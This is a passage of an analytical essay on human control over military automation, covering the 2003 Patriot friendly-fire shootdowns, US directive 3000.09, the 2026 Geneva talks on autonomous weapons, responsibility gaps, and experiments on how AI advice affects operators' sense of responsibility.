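For most of a shift, the crew watches a screen and nothing happens. When a threat appears, they may have a minute or less to check for a reply to the radio query, ask another unit what it sees and consider whether the track behaves like a missile. All of these checks depend on instruments and radio links, since nobody in the vehicle can see the object.

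### The shootdowns of 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Horowitz and Kahn blame the accidents partly on a habit of defaulting to automatic settings, and the inquiries found several other causes.

On the night of March 22–23, 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew shot it down, killing both airmen. According to the British inquiry, published in 2004, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado did not respond to the system's identification query, probably because its identification equipment had failed. The crew believed a missile was heading towards them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

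The inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which limited its access to the wider air picture. The investigators considered the crew fully trained, but said their training had focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

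On April 2, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders had told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby after the loss of the Tornado. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status. In Scharre's account this was not an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

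In January 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot crews had operated the system largely automatically and had learned to trust its software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 flights for every missile. False targets were therefore likely, as they are when a drone searches a town for a few military vehicles. The board called for more operator involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

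### Did use lower the standard?

In their 2021 report *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Tom Watts base their case on air defence accidents. They argue that control is meaningful only if operators understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and can question what the machine proposes. Air defence crews often lack at least one of these. Bode and Watts infer that decades of automation in air defence have established a norm under which a person with a minor, supervisory role still counts as being in control.

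The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a set of recommendations from a team led by Bode, states more cautiously that some current practices "appear to unintentionally lead" to acceptance of a diminished human role.

The Tornado inquiry fits the inference well in one respect. The crew fired at a track that met the criteria they had been given, and the investigators regarded their training as complete. They had done their job by the working standard of the time, although nobody had established what the object was.

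But the fact that people accept a low standard is not evidence that repeated use lowered it. Engineers could have built the low standard into the system, fast missiles could have made it unavoidable, or governments could have chosen it. The table compares what we would expect under each explanation with the record for Patriot.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
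| Routine use lowered the standard | With the same equipment and threat, crews question the system less as the years pass, and instructors come to approve | Crews had learned to trust the software by 2003, but there is no public series of measurements from the 1980s onward |
| The designers set it | Crews have a small role from the first day of service | The system was built to engage automatically in a mass attack |
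| The threat set it | Crews do more of the work when missiles are rare | Operation stayed largely automatic in 2003, with over 4,000 friendly flights per missile |
| Commanders and governments set it | A written rule or order comes first, and practice follows it | Commanders restricted the launchers after the Tornado, but a battery shot down another aircraft ten days later |

The third row is the best evidence for Bode and Watts's claim, because the routine stayed the same after circumstances changed. It isn't decisive, because Iraq did fire ballistic missiles and a crew that waited too long could have let one through. The record fits a more modest claim than theirs, that designers gave crews a small role for good reasons and routine preserved that role in a war where those reasons were weaker.

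The Defense Science Board's criticism of passive supervision after the accidents also counts against a settled norm, since the Board would have had no reason to object if everyone had come to regard such supervision as adequate. Defenders of the inference can reply that criticising a practice is easier than changing crews' habits. John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot for many years, argued in 2017 that training still did too little to prepare crews to supervise the automation. If he was right, the formal standard rose after 2003 while practice lagged behind, which is roughly what a procedural norm would look like.

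Armies could use records they probably have to test whether repeated use changes the standard of adequate judgement. They could check simulator logs to see whether crews questioned fewer tracks in 2000 than in 1985, and training reports to see whether instructors ever failed a crew for firing too readily. Several countries operate Patriot, so researchers could also compare crews who use the same equipment under different national rules. Similar behaviour despite different rules would suggest that the equipment and the routine were responsible, while a steady change over time would suggest that the routine alone was.

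The strongest evidence that repeated use changes the standard would be its spread to cases where the original justification doesn't apply. Brief supervision is defensible when a missile will arrive in a minute. If officers cited Patriot to justify supervising a vehicle-hunting drone just as briefly, even when they had an hour to decide, the practice would have become a norm in Bode and Huelss's sense.

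### A standard that a government wrote

The opposing view is that governments set the standard deliberately, and the obvious evidence is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The directive, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. People drafted, debated and signed this text, so it differs from a norm that nobody proposed.

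The exemptions fit Bode and Huelss's argument better. The 2012 directive did not require the extra review for supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, a job Patriot and Phalanx had done for decades. In 2023, the department extended the exemption to supervised weapons that protect its uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An exemption that first covered a familiar way of saving the lives of people under attack now applies even when only a machine is at risk. We would expect this extension if routine use shaped the standard, although officials may simply have judged the risk to be low.

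The word "appropriate" also leaves a lot open. American diplomats have explained that no single level of human judgement suits every weapon and situation. That is sensible, since a crew facing a missile can't deliberate as long as a commander choosing a bridge to bomb. But someone still has to decide what is appropriate in each case, and the nearest guide is often what crews already do, so a deliberate rule can take its practical content from a procedural norm. Knowing how often reviewers rejected or changed a weapon because it left people too little judgement would help show whether the directive imposes limits beyond existing practice, but the department has published little about its reviews.

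The directive is department policy, not a statute, so its legal status is weaker than its prominence suggests. Senior officials can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The department can also rewrite the directive without congressional approval, though Congress has required notice of changes.

### What states have agreed in Geneva

States have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiaries. Its 128 parties act by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

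In 2025, the draft before the expert group called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, records support for this wording from Australia, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom and the International Committee of the Red Cross, among others. Austria and Belgium would have preferred the stronger word "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the term.

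According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair then moved the phrase from the draft's part on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move matters in practice because a state that believes existing law already requires human judgement can't treat it as optional.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of September 4–5, 2026. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, later listed what it contains, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*:

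- a working description of lethal autonomous weapons
- confirmation that humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement for human judgement and control, with measures for exercising it
- steps to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, so that people can understand its use and likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

The wording on human judgement seems to have changed at the end. On the last day, Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate". This quotation comes from a machine-made United Nations transcript that is not an official record, so it is weak evidence of the adopted wording. Türkiye also said that these words create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

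Other late changes are better documented. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The final text no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

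The loss of the predictability and explainability requirements matters for human judgement. The ICRC argued in August that these requirements, together with a ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, would put the existing prohibition on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The chair's summary suggests that some of this survived, since people must still be able to understand a weapon's likely effects. But the Tornado inquiry traced part of the problem to criteria set long before the crew sat down, and rules that concentrate on the moment of use would leave such criteria largely to manufacturers and armies.

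The agreed text is also not binding. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement, and that both the US and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia said states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves, and Austria warned that many national interpretations could undermine the law. If each state defines the standard alone, existing operating routines will probably shape it more than the Geneva text does, as Bode and Huelss would predict.

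### Which systems the description covers

The September description covers weapons that can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The chair stressed before its adoption that coverage depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or primary function. On that reading, a Patriot battery would probably be covered even when its crew has chosen the semi-automatic mode, because it can still fire by itself.

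He also explained how the experts understood an exception for a "specific group of targets". A weapon may fall outside the description if the people planning an attack have picked out a particular enemy formation and the weapon attacks only that formation. It still fits the description if they give it a category of target and let it find examples. The drone in Zaporizhzhia, which reportedly carried a list of objects such as propane tanks, would therefore count as an autonomous weapon.

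Decision support systems appear to fall outside the description, because software that only recommends a target does not engage it. This is an inference from the wording, and the delegates are not on record as having decided it. A recommendation program connected directly to a launcher might be covered as part of a larger system, but users of the Gospel, Lavender and Maven describe them as leaving the attack to people and other equipment.

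The general laws of war still apply to strikes that decision-support software recommends, but the new wording on human judgement would not. Procedural norms could therefore have their greatest effect in decision support. If an army approves thousands of strikes after 20-second checks and nobody is disciplined, it may treat 20 seconds as an ordinary review in its next manual.

### Two more years

The parties to the convention met again for a review conference from November 16 to the early hours of November 21, 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. Seventy parties, a majority, had backed negotiations by September.

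The conference gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument, according to the AP report in Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. A treaty remains possible because the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, as the UN's disarmament chief pointed out in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiating an instrument in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

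Bode and Huelss warned in 2022 that slow talks could leave diplomats with a fait accompli as armies fielded more weapons with autonomous functions. The work due by 2028 offers a partial test. An instrument that forced armies to change how they operate would show that deliberation can still override routine. If the instrument requires only what existing weapons and crews already do, that would suggest practice has set the standard, or at least limited it. But a weak text could have another cause, because states that own such weapons want to keep them and would probably resist strict rules even if no norm had changed.

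### Improving the routine

The AutoPractices Project is based on the idea that better routines can raise the standard of human judgement, since routines can also lower it. Anna Nadibaidze and Bode prepared the project's toolkit, published in January 2026, with contributions from 49 people in technical, military, legal and political fields. The toolkit covers decision support as well as autonomous weapons, so it includes systems that the Geneva description probably doesn't.

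The toolkit defines human agency more exactly than Bode did in her 2025 brief. People must be able to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects in the relevant context, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in ways that affect how the system is used. The crew that shot down the Tornado clearly met the last condition, since they could have held their fire. They had a minute to deliberate and decide. They largely failed the condition of understanding and foresight, because they didn't know how easily the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile.

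The project divides a system's life into nine stages, from before development to retirement, and makes four main recommendations. Those who commission and design a system should set its objectives and limits early. People at different stages should keep exchanging information about how it performs. Everyone involved, including policymakers, developers, testers and operators, should receive ongoing training in AI and in how people interact with it. Governments and armed forces should draw up their own concrete plans for applying these practices.

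Under the recommendations, Patriot's designers would have had to state which missiles the classification criteria were meant for and where the criteria might fail. Commanders would have had to check whether the criteria suited Iraq. Crews would have practised with false alarms and reported phantom missiles to the engineers. The recommendations look sensible because each of these steps addresses something the inquiries found.

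There is much less evidence that the practices work. The project gathered them through surveys, interviews and workshops, and participants reviewed the drafts. This process can show that experienced people think the advice is sound, but not that crews who follow it make fewer mistakes. The experiments on machine advice lend some support to training, but none tested the toolkit. The toolkit is also based on current AI, and the project expects that AI agents will require changes to some practices.

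An army could run a randomised trial like the one suggested earlier for cadets, but with air defence crews and simulated attacks in which the software labels some friendly aircraft as missiles. It should repeat the trial a year later, because a procedural norm forms over months of ordinary shifts, and a crew that questions the software's labels in the week after a course may have stopped by then.

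## Who is responsible when a targeting decision is shared

The Patriot crew that killed two British airmen in 2003 fired at a track their system had labelled as a missile, as they had been trained to do. Asking whether the crew was responsible combines three questions: who caused the deaths, who deserves blame, and who feels answerable. Investigators establish causes by reconstructing events, while blame requires a moral or legal argument and feelings are a matter for psychology.

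The answers can differ even for a single strike. Suppose a targeting program links an intercepted phone call to the wrong house. Its developer had warned the army in writing that about one match in thirty was wrong. A colonel read the warning but, to keep up the pace of strikes, ordered reviewers to spend at most 30 seconds on each house. A lieutenant approved the strike within that time, a drone pilot fired, and a family died.

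The program and all four people belong to the causal chain. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) calls the problem of picking out the causes that matter "cause selection" and treats it as a first step towards establishing liability. Most of the blame surely belongs to the colonel, who knew about the errors and took away the reviewers' chance to catch them. But the pilot, who couldn't have known about them, may feel worst after watching the house collapse, which the colonel never saw. The program changed which house the army struck, and that is enough for it to have agency in the causal sense, but not enough to make it something anyone could sensibly blame.

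### The responsibility gap

Now suppose that thorough tests had found no such errors and the colonel had given reviewers as long as they needed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when machines learn, there may be nobody left to blame for the harm they do. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in 2007. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, reconstruct the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

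1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what produced it. A careful driver isn't to blame if a wheel comes off a car she has had checked.
2. Some weapons learn, so their programmers and commanders can neither fully predict nor fully control what they do. In some cases, no human has enough control to deserve blame.
3. The weapon doesn't deserve blame either. Sparrow's reason is that responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and nobody can punish a machine that can't suffer.
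4. Some harms therefore leave nobody whom anyone could justly blame.

Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the killing in it, and concludes that armies must not use such weapons. He imagines an aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. No sensor failed and nobody gave a bad order. He thinks blaming the programmer or the commander would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

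That aircraft has far more independence than the weapons described so far. The Zaporizhzhia drone, for example, reportedly searched for objects on a list that people had written. Kneer and Christen note that others attribute the responsibility gap to a system's opacity or complexity, whether or not it learns. That would extend the argument to ordinary recognition software. But a commander who knows a weapon's error rate and the local traffic can foresee the risk of a false match, even without being able to predict or explain any particular one.

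### Replies to the argument

Oimann and Salatino (2024) note in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* that some scholars consider the responsibility gap insurmountable. Others reject the premise that no human has enough control, and reply that commanders are responsible for deploying weapons they cannot predict. The commander didn't control the particular strike but did decide whether to send the weapon, where, and for how long, and people commonly deserve blame for taking unreasonable risks with other people's lives.

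This reply fits military practice well, because commanders already answer for actions they didn't foresee. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) quotes Australian doctrine, which lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has. Many Western forces also say they practise "mission command", in which commanders state what they want to achieve and trust subordinates to decide how.

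The comparison with subordinates is imperfect, though, because a machine can't share the blame for a crime as a soldier can. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, commanders can be liable for crimes by their forces that they should have known about and failed to prevent, but only if someone under their command committed a crime. If only a machine went wrong, prosecutors would have to charge the commander over their own decision. The statute generally requires intent and knowledge for that, so a merely careless commander might escape conviction.

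The reply also doesn't cover a commander who took every reasonable precaution. A sceptic can call the resulting deaths an accident, like the driver's lost wheel, and say that nobody needs to be blamed for them. I find this persuasive for a single strike, but less so for an army that launches thousands of such weapons and can predict roughly how many accidents they will cause.

Another reply also rejects the premise that no human can deserve blame, but it does so by spreading responsibility across the system's life. On this view, a person can deserve part of the blame without having controlled the whole outcome. An engineer may have left ambulances out of the categories, an official may have bought the software without testing it in towns, and an officer may have lowered the threshold. *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025)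 applies a similar lifecycle approach to human agency. However, the small shares of blame may not add up to an amount that matches the harm, and everyone can point to someone else. Written duties at each stage would help, because an investigator could then check who had failed to meet theirs.

The political scientist Mitja Sienknecht proposes "proxy responsibility", in which a person or institution accepts responsibility in advance for what a machine does. She developed the idea for AI that advises governments on going to war, but an army could apply it to targeting by naming an officer who must explain every wrongful strike, arrange compensation and correct the system. This reply is compatible with the view that nobody deserves blame for a given death. It contradicts the premise about human responsibility only if responsibility means a duty to answer for what happened. Institutions can create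 that duty, but they can't make someone guilty by appointing them to bear the guilt.

People use "responsibility gap" for several problems. A survey by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, which Kneer and Christen summarise, distinguishes having no one to blame from having no explanation and from a failure to take on duties beforehand. After the Minab school strike, the public lacked an explanation mainly because the Pentagon hadn't released its report, a problem that more explainable software would not have fixed.

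Some philosophers accept the responsibility gap but reject Sparrow's call for a ban, because they think the weapons' benefits can outweigh the gap. Their case depends on whether the weapons save lives.

### The moral crumple zone

Naming a responsible officer could also produce a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here blaming the nearest person protects the system and its makers.

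One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, and the reactor lost coolant. The operators thought the valve was closed because of a control-room light, which showed only that the system had signalled it to close. The people who designed the display had made this mistake likely, but it was easy to call it operator error.

In the hypothetical strike, the lieutenant is the obvious person to hold responsible, because the lieutenant's name is on the approval. The lieutenant is in a similar position to Davidovic's prosecutor, who signed the charges without seeing the alibi. But investigators can look beyond the person closest to the decision, as the British inquiry into the lost Tornado did when it looked well beyond the crew.

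The moral crumple zone differs from the responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves the blame, but a responsibility gap can lead to a moral crumple zone. John Danaher argues that people want to punish somebody for a harm even when nobody deserves punishment, a mismatch he calls a "retribution gap", and that they may then choose the wrong person.

### Whom observers blame

Kneer and Christen used a story based on Sparrow's example to test how people assign blame. General Smith sends an aircraft to bomb a factory, but its pilot instead bombs surrendering soldiers. The 307 participants, from the United States, Japan and Germany, read one of two versions, in which the pilot was either an experienced human called Woods or an AI system called EMEX2. Participants then rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility from 1 to 7.

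Participants held the machine much less responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale except in Japan, where it did not clearly differ from the midpoint. They rated the general 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations more responsible, depending on the country, when he had sent the machine instead of the human pilot. The combined rating for pilot and general hardly changed.

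Blame therefore seems to move rather than vanish. Some of it moves up to the commander, which fits the view that commanders answer for what they deploy, though people's opinions don't prove that he deserves it. The general still got less blame for the machine's crime than the human pilot got for his own. The blame placed on the software is more worrying, because blaming software can't punish or deter anyone. The story's description of the system as "fully capable of taking its own decisions" did encourage people to blame it.

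The story also has no reviewer who approves the machine's choice, so it can't be used to test whether observers would turn such a person into a moral crumple zone. Other studies complicate the result for commanders. In an experiment by Feier and colleagues, cited by Kneer and Christen, superiors escaped more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than to a person. According to research that Tossell and colleagues review, people blame humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction. Observers might therefore judge a machine more harshly for failing to call off a strike than for starting one.

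### The argument that moral restraint wears down

The political theorist Elke Schwarz is more concerned with how targeting systems affect the people who use them. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, she rejects the assumption that a weapon is a neutral tool whose user stays in charge. Drawing on Hayles's idea of cognitive assemblages, she treats the operator as one element in a network of sensors, software and screens.

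Schwarz thinks this network limits the capacities people need to act morally. The interface directs an operator's attention and shapes how they reason. The operator can't follow how a neural network reached its result, so has little basis for disputing it. The machine also works faster than a person can deliberate. One of her examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles that aims to acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews can manually. The army stresses that a person still chooses from a list of "objects of interest", but Schwarz argues that this choice comes late and leaves few options. Johnson has a similar worry about strategic decisions. In *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, he thinks over-reliance on software and a tendency to treat it as human could undermine moral agency.

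Neil Renic and Schwarz take the argument further in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), where they argue that many of the worst crimes in history were calm and methodical. They are answering supporters of autonomous weapons, who often say that machines would kill more lawfully than soldiers because they feel no rage or fear. Renic and Schwarz argue that systematic killing, which sorts people into categories and processes them by a standard procedure, encourages killers to devalue their victims and erodes the killers' own moral agency. They argue that autonomous weapons reproduce this danger and sometimes intensify it. Screens may add to the danger by presenting a person as a marker with a score.

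One objection is that soldiers have killed systematically without AI. The historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that shot Jews at close range in occupied Poland in 1942. He estimated that only 10–20% of the men assigned to the shootings got out of them, while the rest carried on.

Renic and Schwarz can accept this, since they base their argument on that kind of history and claim only that AI makes an old danger worse. The men who did get out even support their case. When killing requires many people, many have a chance to refuse, as some Australian pilots did in Iraq, and automation removes some of those people. Research outside the military suggests that this loss could matter. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* found that machines were often more likely than humans to carry out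 fully dishonest instructions.

But an army that removes people who might refuse doesn't necessarily weaken the conscience of those who remain, so researchers need evidence about the people still doing the work to support the claim that moral agency erodes.

### What people feel when a machine advises them

Researchers measure the feeling of responsibility by asking people about it, but people may give the answer that makes them look good. Researchers therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding, the tendency to perceive the time between an action and its result as shorter when the action was voluntary. *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) uses this effect as a sign of the "sense of agency", the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. In the paper's flight simulation, the effect weakened as automation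 increased.

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023), in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, used both measures with 31 Belgian military cadets who played drone operators. Leaving an enemy alone meant that five allies would die, but attacking could kill allies nearby. For example, if 20 allies each had a 40% chance of dying, an attack would kill eight on average, three more than holding fire. The cadets worked with basic visual help, then with either a scale that showed the risk or a recommendation on whether to attack.

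On a scale from −100 to 100, the cadets rated their responsibility at 84 with basic help, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The last two ratings didn't differ reliably. Intentional binding and the share of attacks didn't change with the level of assistance. The cadets chose the option with the fewest expected losses 95.8% of the time with the recommendation and 92.6% of the time with the risk scale.

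The cadets felt less responsible when they had more support, but they still felt clearly responsible and their choices got no worse. This is evidence for part of Schwarz's claim and against a simple link between felt responsibility and restraint. However, the advice was designed to be sound. The lives at risk were also those of allies, so the experiment couldn't show whether cadets would take less care over civilians on the other side.

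*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment whose scenarios did put civilians at risk. In it, 36 Belgian cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with and without AI advice. On a 200-point scale, average felt responsibility was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. Time pressure also lowered it, from 73.3 to 70.8. Both changes are small, and the only factor the paper reports as affecting how often participants attacked is the type of scenario.

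The indirect measure has given inconsistent results. In the first Belgian experiment, intentional binding was weaker when the choice was morally difficult, but the same team's *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) found a stronger implicit sense of agency in such cases. Participants again reported less responsibility when they worked with AI, so the self-reports have been more consistent than the indirect measure.

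*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, bears more directly on the fear that people will do wrong because a machine advised it. Cadets and officers received some suggestions that were obviously wrong, and AI assistance made them more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable ones. They felt less responsible overall when they had AI assistance, but they seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI erred, which suggests that their moral engagement had not simply faded.

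The number of options a person has may matter more than whether they receive advice. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people online to oversee a delivery drone in ten emergencies. An AI system left them with six, four, two or one of the possible actions. Those with one option felt less responsible for a crash than the others, but those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Accuracy improved only in the one-option group, so the people who felt least responsible also had the safest drone.

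A reviewer who can only accept or reject a single nomination is in a similar position to the participants with one option, who could also reject it but almost never did. The reviewer has a more meaningful choice, though, because rejecting a nomination can save a family, whereas rejecting the option didn't save the drone. It is unclear whether the lost responsibility moved to the machine, because the paper's abstract reports no change in how participants judged the AI, but its results section reports a significant one.

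Philosophers also worry about "moral deskilling", Shannon Vallor's term for losing the ability to make ethical judgements through lack of practice. No short experiment can measure that, but *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, tested whether machine labels affect decisions. The researchers showed 81 Australian cadets video clips of a person approaching friendly soldiers. AI-style labels, right or wrong, made no significant difference to whether the cadets shot correctly. However, the researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong, and the estimates are imprecise enough to allow a moderate effect.

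People also use other people to escape responsibility. In Tontrup and Sprigman's *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants who involved an AI in dividing $10 with a stranger gave the stranger less, but earlier research had shown people delegating selfish decisions to human agents to escape responsibility too. Orders have a comparable effect on the sense of agency. In *Neural correlates of the sense of agency*, participants either chose freely whether to give a victim a mild shock or followed orders. Their sense of agency was lower under orders, whether they gave the shock themselves or played a commander. The sample was 19 officer cadets and 24 civilians, according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*. An officer who approves a target nominated by a machine is usually under orders too, and none of these experiments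 separates the effect of the machine from that of the orders.
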